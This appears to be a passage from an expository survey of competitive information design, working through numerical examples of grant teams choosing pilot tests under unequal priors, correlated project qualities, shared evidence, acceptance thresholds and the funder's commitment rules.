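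A would also win 0.75 of the time by revealing nothing, if B kept to its test. But B would switch, because against a posterior fixed at 0.4 it could run a study that reaches 0.41 with probability 0.2/0.41, and so win about 0.49 of the time. A's test roughly halves B's best chance of winning. The test is a defence, as it was between equals, but A now has an advantage to protect. If the foundation banned pilot studies, A would win for certain, so the teams disagree over whether anybody should test at all. This conflict doesn't arise when the teams are equal, because each would win half the time with or without the studies.

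The officer gets a project worth 0.4 on average when B is at 0. Otherwise she gets the higher of two draws between 0 and 0.8, which averages 0.533. Overall she expects 0.467, compared with 0.40 under no information and 0.52 under full information. For any p1 up to 1/2 her payoff is

p1 + p2/3.

Full information would give her p1 + p2(1 − p1). The tests therefore close 1/(3(1 − p1)) of the gap, a share that depends only on the stronger team's prior.

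| Priors | B's chance of winning | No information | Equilibrium | Full information | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.400 | 0.510 | 48% |
| 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.467 | 0.520 | 56% |
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.533 | 0.550 | 67% |
| 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.600 | 0.650 | 67% |
| 0.75 and 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.820 | 0.825 | 94% |

In the top three rows the priors have the same sum, and she does better the more unequal they are. Most of the gain comes from having one stronger project to fall back on, but she also loses less to concealment, 0.017 in the third row compared with 0.110 in the first.

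The officer gains, but a good team with a poor reputation does worse than under full disclosure. With priors of 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B, a good project of B's wins with probability 0.67. A bad project of A's wins with probability 0.69, mainly because it beats B's project whenever that one is revealed to be bad. Under full disclosure, B's good project would win with probability 0.80 and A's bad project with probability 0.40.

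### What a stronger rival does to a test

Keep B's prior at 0.2 and let its rival improve:

| Rival's prior | Chance that B's project proves bad | Highest posterior B can reach | B's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.73 | 1 (with probability 0.18) | 0.13 |

B's average posterior is 0.2 in every row, but the posteriors spread further apart. Boleslavsky and Cotton prove in general, including for positive thresholds, that a sender's test is at least as informative when its rival has a higher prior. *Competition in Information Disclosure* contains the same result, stated in terms of how dispersed the posteriors are.

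A sender discloses more when his rival is stronger, because a stronger rival can produce high results more often. A middling result then wins less often, so the sender moves probability from the middle to the top. His average result cannot change, so he must also accept more failures. When the senders' qualities are correlated as well as unequal, disclosure can increase further. Au and Kawai, in *Competitive Disclosure of Correlated Information*, find that both senders approach full disclosure as the correlation nears its maximum.

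"At least as informative" includes the case of no change, and when t = 0 the stronger team, A, does not change its test. The test depends only on p1, so A tests just as thoroughly against a rival with a prior of 0.01 as against an equal. This is the least believable part of the solution. With priors of 0.4 and 0.01, B wins 1.25% of the time. If A revealed nothing, B could raise that to about 2.4%. A pilot study costs money, and a team would probably skip it if doing so lowered its chance of winning by only about one percentage point.

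### Small leads under an acceptance threshold

The weaker team's test can also stay the same when the threshold is positive. Suppose the foundation gains 3 from a good project and loses 2 from a bad one, so the officer funds no project with a posterior below t = 0.4. Two teams with priors of 0.3 then each end with a posterior of 0 half the time and otherwise spread their posterior evenly between 0.4 and 0.8. Posteriors between 0 and 0.4 are useless to a team because they never win.

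If A's prior rises to 0.4, A has more good projects to distribute among its grades. In equilibrium, it uses them to raise some of the projects that used to end at 0. Out of 100 projects, there were 50 of these, and A raises 25 of them to exactly 0.4, which takes 10 good projects. Its other results don't change. A project at 0.4 wins when B's project has proved bad.

B has no reason to respond, because its failures lose regardless of what A does and its successes beat a posterior of 0.4 just as they beat a posterior of 0. B still wins 0.375 of the time. A's chance rises from 0.375 to 0.5, and the whole increase comes from cases in which the foundation would otherwise have funded nobody.

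This continues until A has no failures left to rescue, at a prior of 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. Boleslavsky and Cotton's condition for it is

√(p1² − p2²) ≤ t,

and here √(0.25 − 0.09) is exactly 0.4. (If both priors are high enough, at least 0.75 in this example, both teams disclose everything and a difference between them has no effect on either test.) Above 0.5, A puts its extra good projects into higher grades and B has to react. Once A's prior reaches 0.85, B discloses everything, even with a prior of 0.3. A itself does not. With a prior of 0.88, it gives 20 of every 100 projects a grade that leaves the officer at exactly 0.4, and the other 80 a grade that proves them good. The 20 include 8 good projects, which A uses to make 12 bad ones just acceptable.

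The officer gains nothing when A improves from 0.3 to 0.5, because all the additional projects she funds are at the threshold, where she is indifferent between funding and refusing. Her expected payoff is 0.83 at both values, whereas under full information it would rise from 1.53 to 1.95.

When t = 0, any lead, however small, changes B's test, because equal teams have no failures at 0 for a slightly stronger team to rescue. A small lead changes the test only slightly. With priors of 0.31 and 0.29, B's test shows its project to be bad only 6% of the time.

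### When there may be no equilibrium

The results so far assume that quality is either good or bad. Du and colleagues observed that with more general qualities, a contest between unequal senders may have no equilibrium.

Suppose, for example, everybody knows that B's project is worth exactly 1/2. No test can change that figure, so B has nothing to decide. A's project is good with probability 0.3, and A needs a posterior above 1/2 to be sure of beating B. A study that aims for 0.51 reaches it 58.8% of the time, and one that aims for 0.501 reaches it 59.9% of the time. A can get as close to a 60% chance of winning as it likes, but if it aims for exactly 0.5, the officer tosses a coin and A's chance falls to 30%. For any target above 0.5, a slightly lower one is better, so A has no best test and the game has no equilibrium. If both projects were known to be worth exactly 1/2, neither team could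 affect the outcome and the coin would decide it, which is trivially an equilibrium.

The lump in B's prior at 1/2 prevents an equilibrium. If B's quality is instead uniform between 0.49 and 0.51, an equilibrium exists. In it, B discloses its quality exactly, while A's test gives a result of 0.51 with probability 0.588 and 0 otherwise. A no longer gains by lowering its result slightly, since a result below 0.51 would lose to some of B's projects. B gains nothing by changing its test, because it can't produce a result above 0.51.

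The existence theorem of Du and colleagues excludes such lumps, known as point masses, from the senders' priors. They prove it by approximating the contest with simpler ones. *Algorithmic Information Design for Searchers with Uncertain Alternatives* gives a proof along the same lines for a model in which the receiver also pays to inspect proposals:

1. Restrict qualities and test results to a grid. Each sender then has finitely many basic tests to choose from, and Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in which the senders may randomise.
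2. Make the grid finer and finer. Some sequence of these equilibria settles down to a limit, and the limiting tests are feasible.
3. Check that the limit is itself an equilibrium.

The third step needs the most care because two senders' results might converge to the same point. The limit would then contain ties that none of the earlier games had, and the chances of winning would jump. The proof in *Competitive Information Design in Sequential Search*, an earlier version of the same work, rules out such jumps.

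If a team's prior has no point masses, any lump in its results must mix projects of different quality. The team can then split the lump, raising most of it slightly and dropping a small remainder, and win the contests it used to tie. So the two teams cannot both have a lump at the same value in equilibrium. B's lump at 1/2 could not be split because its projects were identical.

Good-or-bad priors, which the theorem doesn't cover, have point masses only at 0 and 1. A point mass at a posterior between 0 and 1 mixes good projects with bad ones, so a team can split it. Ties at a posterior of 1 are harmless, as they were between equal teams. Only the weaker team has a point mass at 0, so no ties occur there. The condition of Du and colleagues is sufficient for an equilibrium but not necessary, as the tests for priors of 0.4 and 0.2 show.

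*Competition in Information Disclosure* allows unequal senders and reports that an equilibrium exists for general levels of quality, which is in some tension with the example. The difference may come from how ties are broken. An equilibrium does exist in the example if the officer funds A whenever she is indifferent, just as the judge convicts when she is indifferent. Another remedy is to add a little noise, as Banerjee and colleagues do in *The Price of Competitive Information Disclosure*, where they describe a variant in which the receiver sees each result with a small random error. A small change in a result then changes the chance of winning only slightly, and they prove that an equilibrium exists.

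Du and colleagues characterise the equilibrium for two senders with general qualities and give a method for computing it. A formula as short as the one for good-or-bad qualities is unlikely, because a test can no longer produce every distribution with the right average, and each sender's mixing depends on what the other can produce.

### What the equal-priors assumption does

With two teams, good-or-bad quality and committed tests, assuming equal priors simplifies the analysis and has little effect on the results. If A's prior is 0.31 and B's is 0.29, instead of 0.30 each, B's chance of winning falls from 50% to 47% and the officer's expected payoff rises from 0.400 to 0.407. The equilibrium is still unique and still has less than full disclosure. Without tests, the same difference in priors means that A always wins, whereas with equal priors the officer would toss a coin.

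The assumption of identical priors matters more with three or more teams. When teams are identical, symmetry reduces the problem to finding one test, as in the uniqueness theorem of Au and Kawai. When they are unequal, there is no symmetric equilibrium, and conceding some contests while copying the favourite in the rest no longer solves the problem. Suppose three teams with three different priors all used the whole range from 0 to T, with T below 1. At least one of them would have no lump at 0. The other two would then face the same line, running from the origin to 1 at T. Their tests would have to be identical, which is impossible for teams with different priors. So at least one team has to leave part of the range unused.

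The solution is manageable if the two weaker teams have the same prior. Suppose A's prior is 0.33 and B's and C's are both 0.18. In one equilibrium, every team's posteriors range from 0 to 0.81. B and C each prove their projects bad half the time and win with probability 2/9, and A wins with probability 5/9. A's top posterior of 0.81 lies between the 0.99 it would have against two rivals with priors of 0.33 and the 0.66 it would have against B alone. The officer's expected payoff is 0.462, compared with 0.33 under no information and 0.55 under full information.

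When quality has many levels, full disclosure also remains an equilibrium if the teams' priors differ slightly, unless the convexity condition for it was only barely met with identical priors.

The known guarantees are loose when there are many senders with unequal priors. In a two-team contest with good-or-bad projects and t = 0, the officer's payoff under full information is at most 1.5 times her equilibrium payoff, and the ratio gets close to 1.5 only when the priors are nearly equal and very small. For any number of senders with unequal priors, Banerjee and colleagues prove a limit of 22.19 on this ratio, provided that an equilibrium exists and no project harms the receiver. The limit also holds when she can choose several projects and when senders care about their own quality to different degrees. It falls to 4 if the senders are identical and care only about winning. The worst case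 they construct has a ratio of only 2, and its priors are equal, so the limit of 22.19 may reflect the difficulty of the proof more than how badly an officer fares when the applicants are unequal.

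## Correlated qualities and senders who know the same facts

In the contests so far, the projects' qualities were independent. If both projects instead rely on the same unproven laboratory technique, their qualities are positively correlated, and a successful pilot by B is also good news about A.

The table gives three joint distributions in which A's prior is 0.4 and B's is 0.2.

| Qualities | Both good | Only A good | Only B good | Both bad |
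|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Correlated | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| Maximum correlation | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.60 |

Positive correlation moves probability from the two middle columns to the outer ones. The correlation is highest when B's project is good only if A's is.

### The underdog's handicap

The officer always funds one project (t = 0), so her choice matters only when exactly one of them is good. After seeing both results, she funds A if A's project is more likely than B's to be the only good one. Before any tests, it is 2.7 times as likely as B's to be the only good one if qualities are independent, and 4.3 times as likely in the correlated row.

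Suppose A reveals nothing, and B runs a study that raises the belief about B to 0.4. If the qualities were independent, the teams would be tied. In the correlated row, A's project is good with probability 0.14/0.20 = 0.7 if B's is good and 0.26/0.80 = 0.325 if B's is bad. B's result therefore raises the belief about A to 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.325 = 0.475, and A wins. B needs a result of 0.52 to tie. At maximum correlation, it would need a result of 1, which is proof that its project is good.

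Au and Kawai call this the *underdog-handicap effect*. B's middling results no longer win, so B gains by moving probability towards higher results, and A then faces a rival with more extreme results. They prove that when this effect operates alone, both teams' tests become more informative as the correlation rises. The handicap disappears if the priors are equal, because "only A good" and "only B good" are then equally likely at every level of correlation.

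### The good-news curse

The second effect remains when the priors are equal. Suppose both priors are 0.3, with probability 0.15 that both projects are good, 0.15 that only A's is good, 0.15 that only B's is good, and 0.55 that both are bad. B's project is then good with probability 0.5 if A's is good, and about 0.21 if A's is bad. So if A gets a strong result, B is more likely to get one too.

Suppose B uses the uniform test from the independent case. A result of 0.5 for A now wins with probability 0.822 instead of 0.833, and a result of 0.1 wins with probability 0.178 instead of 0.167. Good results are therefore less valuable and poor ones more valuable, which weakens a team's reason to spread out its posteriors. Au and Kawai call this the *good-news curse* and prove that with equal priors it makes the tests less informative as the correlation rises.

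In equilibrium, each team's chance of winning is still linear in its own result. Here the posteriors again range from 0 to 0.6 but are slightly more concentrated around 0.3. The middle third of the range, from 0.2 to 0.4, contains 35% of them, compared with 33% under independence and 39% as the correlation approaches its maximum.

The curse barely lowers the officer's payoff. The tests close 47% of the gap between her expected payoffs with no information (0.30) and full information (0.45), compared with 48% under independence. Her expected payoff falls from 0.400 under independence to 0.370, mainly because the chance that at least one project is good falls from 51% to 45% when the projects are correlated.

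### Which effect dominates

Only the curse operates when the priors are equal. When they differ, the handicap also operates and works against the curse. Au and Kawai show that the handicap dominates when the correlation is high, so both teams' tests approach full disclosure as the correlation nears its maximum.

The correlation needed to make B's handicap severe depends on A's lead, because the handicap is severe only when the probability that B's project alone is good is small compared with the difference between the priors. If the priors are 0.31 for A and 0.29 for B, and the probability that only B's project is good is 0.14, B needs a result of 0.41 to match a 0.40 from A. In that case, the curse probably outweighs the handicap.

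Suppose the priors are 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B. When the correlation is near its maximum, B can rarely win without proving its project good, so it fully reveals whether each project is good or bad. A must then prove its own good projects to have an even chance against a project B has proven good. A leaves slight doubt about its bad projects, which is enough to beat those B has proven bad. B therefore wins only when its project is good, and then only half the time, so it wins about 0.10 of the time overall, compared with 0.25 under independence.

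The officer learns nearly everything in this limit but gains nothing from it. If B's project is never good alone, she does just as well by always funding A, so she expects 0.40 with or without the tests. With independent qualities, the tests are less informative, but she expects 0.467.

### When two teams tell the truth

Correlation has a different effect when the officer can refuse both teams. Teja and colleagues study a receiver who gains 1 from a good project, loses 1 from a bad one, and splits ties evenly. Her acceptance threshold is therefore 1/2. They find that it is an equilibrium for both teams to use fully revealing tests exactly when half the probability that both projects are good is at least the probability that only A's is good, and at least the probability that only B's is.

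The condition comes from comparing a gain and a loss. Suppose A discloses everything, and B gives a share s of its good projects the same grade as some of its bad ones. A project with that grade loses whenever A's project is good. When A's is bad, the officer accepts B's project only if at least half of the projects with that grade are good, so B can include up to one bad project for each good one.

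- It gains s times the probability that only its own project is good, because it can rescue that many bad projects.
- It loses s times half the probability that both are good, because those good projects would have won half their contests against A's good ones.

B has no reason to blur its results if the loss is at least as large as the gain.

| Joint prior | Half the chance that both are good | Chance that only a given one is good | Truth an equilibrium? |
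|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49, 0.15, 0.15, 0.21 | 0.245 | 0.150 | Yes |
| Independent, each 0.64 | 0.205 | 0.230 | No |
| Independent, each 0.70 | 0.245 | 0.210 | Yes |
| Independent, each 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.250 | No |

The first row is the example Teja and colleagues use, and it lists the probabilities in the same order as the earlier table. Each project is good with probability 0.64 in both rows, so the rows differ only in correlation. In the second row, B could mix 36 of its 64 good projects with all 36 of its bad ones, so that the officer believes a project from the mixture is good with probability exactly 1/2. This would raise B's chance of winning from 0.435 to 0.450. For independent teams with equal priors, truth-telling is an equilibrium only if the prior is at least 2/3.

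So correlation supports full disclosure here even though the priors are equal, whereas it made tests less informative in Au and Kawai's model. The threshold accounts for the difference. When t = 0, a team can give its bad projects a chance of winning by mixing only a few good ones with them. At a threshold of 1/2, it must mix one good project with each bad one, and with correlated qualities that good project, if disclosed, would often have met a good rival and won the coin toss.

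The officer expects 0.79 from truthful teams in the first row, less than the 0.87 that full information about the independent projects in the second row would give. Teja and colleagues also study receivers who commit to a selection rule in advance, for whom the condition on the prior is unnecessary.

### Senders who can test the same things

Even when the projects' qualities are correlated, each team tests only its own project. The second change lets both teams gather evidence about the same facts, for example by allowing each to run pilots on both projects. Gentzkow and Kamenica ask when competition between such senders is guaranteed not to reduce the information a receiver gets.

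Their condition is that the available tests are *Blackwell-connected*: whatever the other senders reveal, each sender acting alone can bring about any more informative outcome that all of them could have produced together. Two drug companies meet this condition if each can run any number of trials on both drugs. It fails if each may test only its own drug, because company A then cannot supply missing information about company B's drug. It also fails if both can study the same question but each can run only a limited number of trials.

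When the condition holds, an equilibrium in which the senders do not randomise is never less informative than the outcome they would choose by colluding. Suppose the collusive outcome were more informative than such an equilibrium. At least one sender must prefer the collusive outcome, or the senders would not have chosen it together. That sender could add the missing information alone, so the supposed equilibrium is not an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica also prove that if the condition fails, competition reduces information for some preferences.

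They illustrate the converse with two drugs, each effective with probability 0.2. Half the consumers always buy the drug that looks better, and the other half buy a drug only if its chance of being effective is above 0.5. Each firm reveals either everything or nothing about its own drug, and its payoff is its share of all consumers.

| | Firm 2 reveals nothing | Firm 2 reveals its drug |
|---|---|---|
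| Firm 1 reveals nothing | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.40, 0.20 |
| Firm 1 reveals its drug | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.34, 0.34 |

Both firms would gain if both revealed, but each does better by staying silent whatever the other does, so consumers learn nothing. If each firm could also test its rival's drug, exposing the rival would raise its payoff from 0.25 to 0.40, and full revelation would be an equilibrium.

The firms stay silent because their tests are all-or-nothing. If any test were available, firm 1 could run a study that puts the belief about its drug at 0.206 in 97% of cases and at 0 otherwise. It would then win nearly all the consumers who always buy, a share of about 0.49. The same kind of undercutting ruled out silence in the grant contest. So when each sender can test only his own proposal, competition can still produce a lot of information, but no general theorem guarantees it.

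### Why a shared fact comes out

Suppose that exactly one of the two projects is good, that each is equally likely to be the good one, and that both teams can test which it is. Let x be the officer's belief that A's project is the good one. If the evidence left x at 0.7, B could add a test that moves x to either 1 or 0.49. The probability of moving to 0.49 is 0.3/0.51 ≈ 0.59, so B would win more than half of the contests it had been losing. At any x strictly between 0 and 1, at least one team can gain by adding such a test, so in equilibrium x must be 0 or 1 and the officer learns which project is good.

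This belief-by-belief method comes from Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*. They prove that, with two or more senders, an outcome is an equilibrium exactly when no sender would want to add a test at any of the beliefs it produces. The method assumes that a sender can tie his own test to his rival's. In the example, B's extra test applies only when A's result has left the officer's belief at 0.7, which two laboratories working separately cannot arrange.

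*Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* models two senders who test the same fact, with results that are independent given that fact. Suppose A's test leaves the officer's belief that his project is good at 0.7 or 0.3 with equal probability. B can commission a separate test that proves A's project good a third of the time and otherwise would, by itself, lower her belief from 0.5 to 0.25. Combined with A's 0.7, that lower result makes the odds in A's favour 7/3 × 1/3 = 7/9, so her belief falls to 0.44 and she funds B. Combined with A's 0.3, it leaves her belief lower still. B therefore wins 2/3 of the time, against 1/2 if the fact were fully revealed. A sender can gain in the same way against any test that sometimes leaves doubt, because he can make his own results extreme enough to outweigh the rival's inconclusive ones.

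The theorem covers senders with directly opposed interests and any number of possible facts. The receiver learns everything in every equilibrium unless, for some pair of possibilities, no sender cares what she believes about which is true. In the grant contest with t = 0, the only such pair is "both good" and "both bad", since the teams are equally matched in either case. She funds one of them either way, so she loses nothing by not knowing which case it is. With p = 0.3, she therefore gets 0.51 in every equilibrium if each team can test both projects, compared with 0.40 when each tests only its own.

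The result still holds if the senders start with some private information, unless they are nearly certain. A version of it holds if each sender can run only one basic trial but can repeat it as often as he likes. The result can fail if the senders have only a few tests to choose from.

### What rivals agree to leave hidden

Much depends here on the senders' interests being opposed, and a threshold makes them less opposed. Suppose there are two independent projects, each good with probability 0.64, and an officer who gains 1 from funding a good project and loses 1 from funding a bad one. Both teams can test both projects, and each runs the same test. It shows whether one project is better than the other, but if they are equal, it does not show whether both are good or both are bad. The projects are both good with probability 0.41 and both bad with probability 0.13, so the officer funds one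 of them when the test shows they are equal.

Neither team gains by changing its test. A team cannot hide what the other's test reveals, and the only extra information it could reveal is which equal pairs are bad, in which case neither team would get the money. Each team wins half the time, compared with 0.435 under full revelation, while the officer expects 0.74 instead of 0.87. The teams compete over which project is better, but both benefit from hiding that neither is good enough.

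Full revelation is also an equilibrium in this example, as it always is when two or more senders can each reveal everything, even if they would all rather reveal nothing. Gentzkow and Kamenica call that prediction seemingly unappealing and find it more natural to expect the least informative equilibrium, since every sender weakly prefers the less informative of two comparable equilibria. An officer who lets applicants test each other's projects should therefore not count on 0.87.

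*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) applies multi-sender persuasion to AI systems whose providers' interests differ from the user's. A doctor might consult several medical models, each of which values good treatment but also favours the drugs of the company behind it. If the user's interests are close to some weighted average of the providers' interests, and a perfectly aligned model could lead her to her best action, she does as well in every equilibrium as she would with that model. If she instead tries all the models and signs up with the best, she does nearly as well even without the second condition. In the doctor's case, the average is close to her interests because the biases towards particular drugs cancel. They would not cancel if every provider preferred that she prescribe some drug rather than none, which is the same problem as two bad projects.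 The experiments mostly test the averaging condition. In one, language models given 100 rewordings of one prompt rated 1,000 ethical scenarios, and a weighted mixture of their ratings matched the original prompt's ratings much better than any single rewording's ratings did. Simulations of providers responding to one another also agreed with the theory, but real providers may not choose their models as the equilibrium assumes.

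### Cross-checking free reports

Senders who know the same facts can also make cheap talk more informative, because the receiver can compare their reports. Suppose a foundation sets the budget of a project shared by two teams. Both teams know the right amount but want somewhat more. The foundation asks them to submit figures at the same time and pays the lower one. If one team reports the right amount, the other can't raise the budget by asking for more and would only lower it by asking for less, so both report the right amount. A single team with the same bias could credibly give only a range.

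Vijay Krishna and John Morgan (2001) studied two experts who know the same fact and speak in turn. They found that experts biased in opposite directions can be induced to reveal everything if the first may rebut the second. Marco Battaglini (2002) showed that when the facts have several dimensions, two senders can almost always support full revelation, roughly because the receiver can rely on each sender for the aspect on which that sender has no reason to mislead her. As Gentzkow and Kamenica point out, both of Battaglini's senders observe the same thing, so the second would add nothing if there were no conflict of interest. Competition does not always help. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* identifies a mechanism that leads senders to reveal more in some settings and less in others, including settings in which misreporting is costly.

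Cross-checking works only if the senders care about something besides winning. Suppose both grant applicants know both qualities, write at the same time and want only the grant. The officer doesn't know the qualities, so her response to a given pair of letters cannot depend on them. The applicants therefore play the same zero-sum game whatever the qualities are, and a zero-sum game gives A the same chance of winning in every equilibrium. A wins as often when only B's project is good as when only A's is, and the officer stays at 0.30.

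If each team knows only its own quality, she has no second report on the same project to compare with the first. If the qualities are correlated, B's letter is weak evidence about A's project, but that is not enough to keep A honest, because a stronger letter from A still never does worse than a weaker one.

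## What the receiver can do to learn more

So far the officer has funded whichever project looked best after the tests. Each team designs its test around how she chooses, so she can change what she learns by choosing differently. Suppose again that the teams have independent qualities and commit to their tests in advance.

### A minimum standard

If a good project gives the officer a payoff of 1 − t and a bad one gives her −t, a project with posterior x is worth x − t to her, and she rejects any project with x below t. Boleslavsky and Cotton solve this contest for any pair of priors. When the priors are equal, the condition for full disclosure is a single comparison.

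Suppose B discloses everything. If A proves that its project is good, the project beats a bad rival and ties with a good one, so it wins with probability 1 − p/2. A could instead give its good projects the same grade as some bad ones, adding just enough bad ones to leave the officer's posterior at t. Each good project then supports 1/t projects at that grade, itself included, and each of these wins whenever B's project is bad, with probability 1 − p. Full disclosure is an equilibrium if this mixture does no better than proof:

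(1 − p)/t ≤ 1 − p/2, which means p ≥ 2(1 − t)/(2 − t).

A grade between t and 1 wins no more often than t does and uses up more good projects, so A has no better deviation.

| Threshold (t) | Lowest prior at which both teams disclose everything |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.857 |
| 0.50 | 0.667 |
| 0.75 | 0.400 |
| 0.90 | 0.182 |

At t = 0, one good project can support any number of bad ones, so the teams never disclosed everything in the basic case.

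When good projects are rarer, the teams conceal something. If p is at most (1 − t²)/2, each test leaves the officer at 0 with some probability a, and otherwise spreads her posterior evenly between t and a top value T. As before, a team's chance of winning must be a straight line kx over the posteriors it uses. A posterior of T always wins, so k = 1/T. A posterior of t beats only a rival at 0, so a = t/T. The average posterior must equal the prior, which gives

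(1 − t/T)(t + T)/2 = p, and therefore T = p + √(p² + t²).

With t = 0.5 and p = 0.3, each test shows that the project is bad 57% of the time and otherwise leaves the posterior between 0.5 and 0.883. For priors between the two bounds, the tests also prove that some projects are good. At p = 0.5, the posterior after a test is 0 with probability 0.41, 1 with probability 0.34, and otherwise between 0.5 and 0.79.

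Both a and T rise with t, so a stricter officer gets more extreme results and hence more informative tests. At p = 0.3, a threshold of 0.5 closes 56% of the gap between no information and full information, compared with 48% when t = 0. Without a threshold, a middling result can beat a weaker rival. With one, results below the threshold win nothing, so the teams stop producing them.

### Fewer places

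Suppose now that the foundation has money for both projects. Each team then faces only the fixed threshold, as the prosecutor did, so the officer gains nothing from a project with p below t. A project with a higher prior needs no evidence, and she funds it for an expected gain of p − t. With money for only one project, the teams have to beat each other as well. At t = 0.5 she expects:

| Prior (p) | Room for both | Room for one |
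|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.142 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.325 |
| 0.7 | 0.400 | 0.455 |
| 0.9 | 0.800 | 0.495 |

At p = 0.3, she funds a project 68% of the time under the contest, and the winner's posterior averages 0.71, well above the threshold. At p = 0.9, she learns everything from the contest, but this is worth little to her. She gets a good project 99% of the time, and 81% of the time she turns away a second good one. With room for both, she learns nothing, funds both, and accepts that one project in ten will be bad. The two columns are equal at p = √3 − 1, or about 0.73.

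A second place can hurt the receiver because it removes the teams' reason to produce evidence. If their evidence were fixed, it could not hurt her, because she could leave it empty. Boleslavsky and Cotton prove that one place is strictly better whenever either prior is at or below t. If both priors are below t, two places give her nothing. If only the weaker team's prior is below t, two places give her only the stronger project's expected gain. She could get the same with one place by ignoring the evidence and funding the stronger team, and she does better by using the evidence. With priors of 0.7 and 0.4 and t = 0.5, two places are worth 0.200 to her and one place is worth 0.295.

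They suggest that a philanthropist may do well to endow a foundation with less money than it could spend, and that voters may gain when legislatures run short of funds. The second suggestion goes far beyond a model with two proposals and free tests. The argument also depends on applicants who would stop testing if money were plentiful, but some test for their own reasons.

### Applicants who choose how hard to work

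Both results take project quality as given. Boleslavsky, Carlin and Cotton (2021) drop that assumption in *A Model of Challenge Funds*, where a large population of applicants competes for grants. Each applicant has an idea with potential ρ, where ρ² is uniform between 0 and 1, and chooses an effort q. His project then succeeds with probability ρq. He values a grant at 1, and his effort reduces his payoff by q². The fund sees each project's probability of success and can support a share σ of the applicants.

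If the fund does no further evaluation, it supports the applicants with the highest probability of success, which sets a minimum probability for receiving a grant. Applicants who can reach this minimum at a cost below 1 do exactly enough to reach it, and the rest do nothing. A share σ of applicants must reach the minimum, so it equals √(1 − σ), and the share of all applicants who receive a grant and succeed is σ√(1 − σ).

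If the fund can instead see exactly which projects will succeed, it supports only those. When it has enough money for all of them, an applicant's chance of a grant is ρq, so his optimal effort is ρ/2 and a quarter of all projects succeed. When it has less money, every grant still goes to a project that will succeed.

| Share of applicants the fund can support | Successes, no evaluation | Successes, perfect evaluation |
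|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.100 |
| 0.25 | 0.217 | 0.250 |
| 0.50 | 0.354 | 0.250 |
| 0.67 | 0.385 | 0.250 |
| 0.90 | 0.285 | 0.250 |

Without evaluation, funding more than two thirds of applicants reduces the number of successes, because the bar falls faster than the number of grants rises. Perfect evaluation is better than none only while grants are scarce, up to about 30% of applicants. Beyond that it weakens effort, because a sound proposal no longer wins a grant without luck. Boleslavsky and colleagues conclude that a funder who demands full proof can do worse than one who lets applicants design their own pilots or demands no proof. This supports limiting places and weakens the case for getting as much information as possible.

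### Promising how to choose

Boleslavsky and Cotton describe limited capacity as a substitute for commitment. A foundation with one grant cannot fund two projects, so the limit is credible without a promise. An officer who can make credible promises can do better than that, at least when quality is fixed. Suppose she has room for both projects at t = 0.5 and p = 0.3, and promises to fund only projects that the evidence proves good. Each team can then do no better than to prove every good project it has. Her expected payoff is 2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.30, twice what she got when she could fund only one project.

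A promise also works when a bad project costs her nothing. The teams respond to the cut-off she applies, whatever her reason for applying it, so the formulas for a genuine threshold carry over to one she merely announces. With one grant and p = 0.3:

| Announced cut-off | Chance that she funds nobody | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.400 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.438 |
| 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.482 |
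| 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.505 |
| 0.824 or higher | 0.49 | 0.510 |

From 0.824 upwards both teams disclose everything, and she reaches the ceiling. She turns both away only when both projects are bad.

Teja and colleagues look for a less drastic promise that works for every prior, including correlated ones, where the rule of funding the best-looking project sustains the truth only under conditions on the prior. In their simplest version the officer funds team i with a probability that she computes from her beliefs after seeing all the results. She takes every combination of qualities in which i's project is good, divides the probability of that combination by the number of good projects in it, and adds up the answers. With two teams, A's probability is

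P(only A is good) + ½ · P(both are good).

The proof that truth is an equilibrium takes three steps.

1. The formula is a weighted sum of the officer's posterior probabilities, with fixed weights.
2. Each posterior probability averages out to its prior, whatever tests the teams use. So the formula also averages out to its value at the prior.
3. Team i's overall chance of winning is therefore the same for every test that any team might run, and no team gains by departing from the truth.

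The argument holds for any number of teams and does not require independence. If every team tells the truth, she funds a good project whenever there is one, which is the most she can get.

Suppose two independent projects each have a prior of 0.5, the threshold is 0.5, and team B discloses everything. Under the usual rule, A wins with probability 0.375 if it also discloses everything. If A reveals nothing, it wins with probability 0.5, because the receiver accepts its project whenever B's is bad. Under the promised rule, if A reveals nothing, it wins with probability 0.5 when B's project is bad and 0.25 when B's is good, which averages 0.375. The promise therefore requires her to give A the grant one time in four when she knows that B's project is good and has learned nothing about A's.

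She would rather not do that when the moment comes, and if A thinks there is any chance that she will break her word and pick the better-looking project, A does better by staying silent than by telling the truth. The promise to fund only proved projects withstands much more doubt. A silent team then never wins if she keeps her word and wins half the time if she breaks it, so in this example telling the truth remains an equilibrium as long as she keeps her word at least a quarter of the time.

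The linear rule has a second weakness. It gives a team the same chance whichever test the team chooses, so any combination of tests is an equilibrium, including truth by everyone and silence by everyone. Teja and colleagues note that their theorem guarantees only that a truthful equilibrium exists. Their conditions do allow the receiver to promise less than the formula when the results leave her in doubt. If she halves a team's probability whenever she is less than certain about that team, blurring lowers the team's chance, and truth becomes its best choice whatever the others do.

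While the teams are truthful, either promise tells her to do what she would have done anyway. She never has to carry out the unattractive part, so the promise is easy to keep, but the teams never see her keep it against her own interest. A foundation could publish its rule and hold any lottery in public. An outsider would still find it hard to check that she had worked out the right odds from the evidence, and Teja and colleagues say they have not analysed what happens when she estimates them with error. A bar such as "no grant without a successful trial" is easier to audit.

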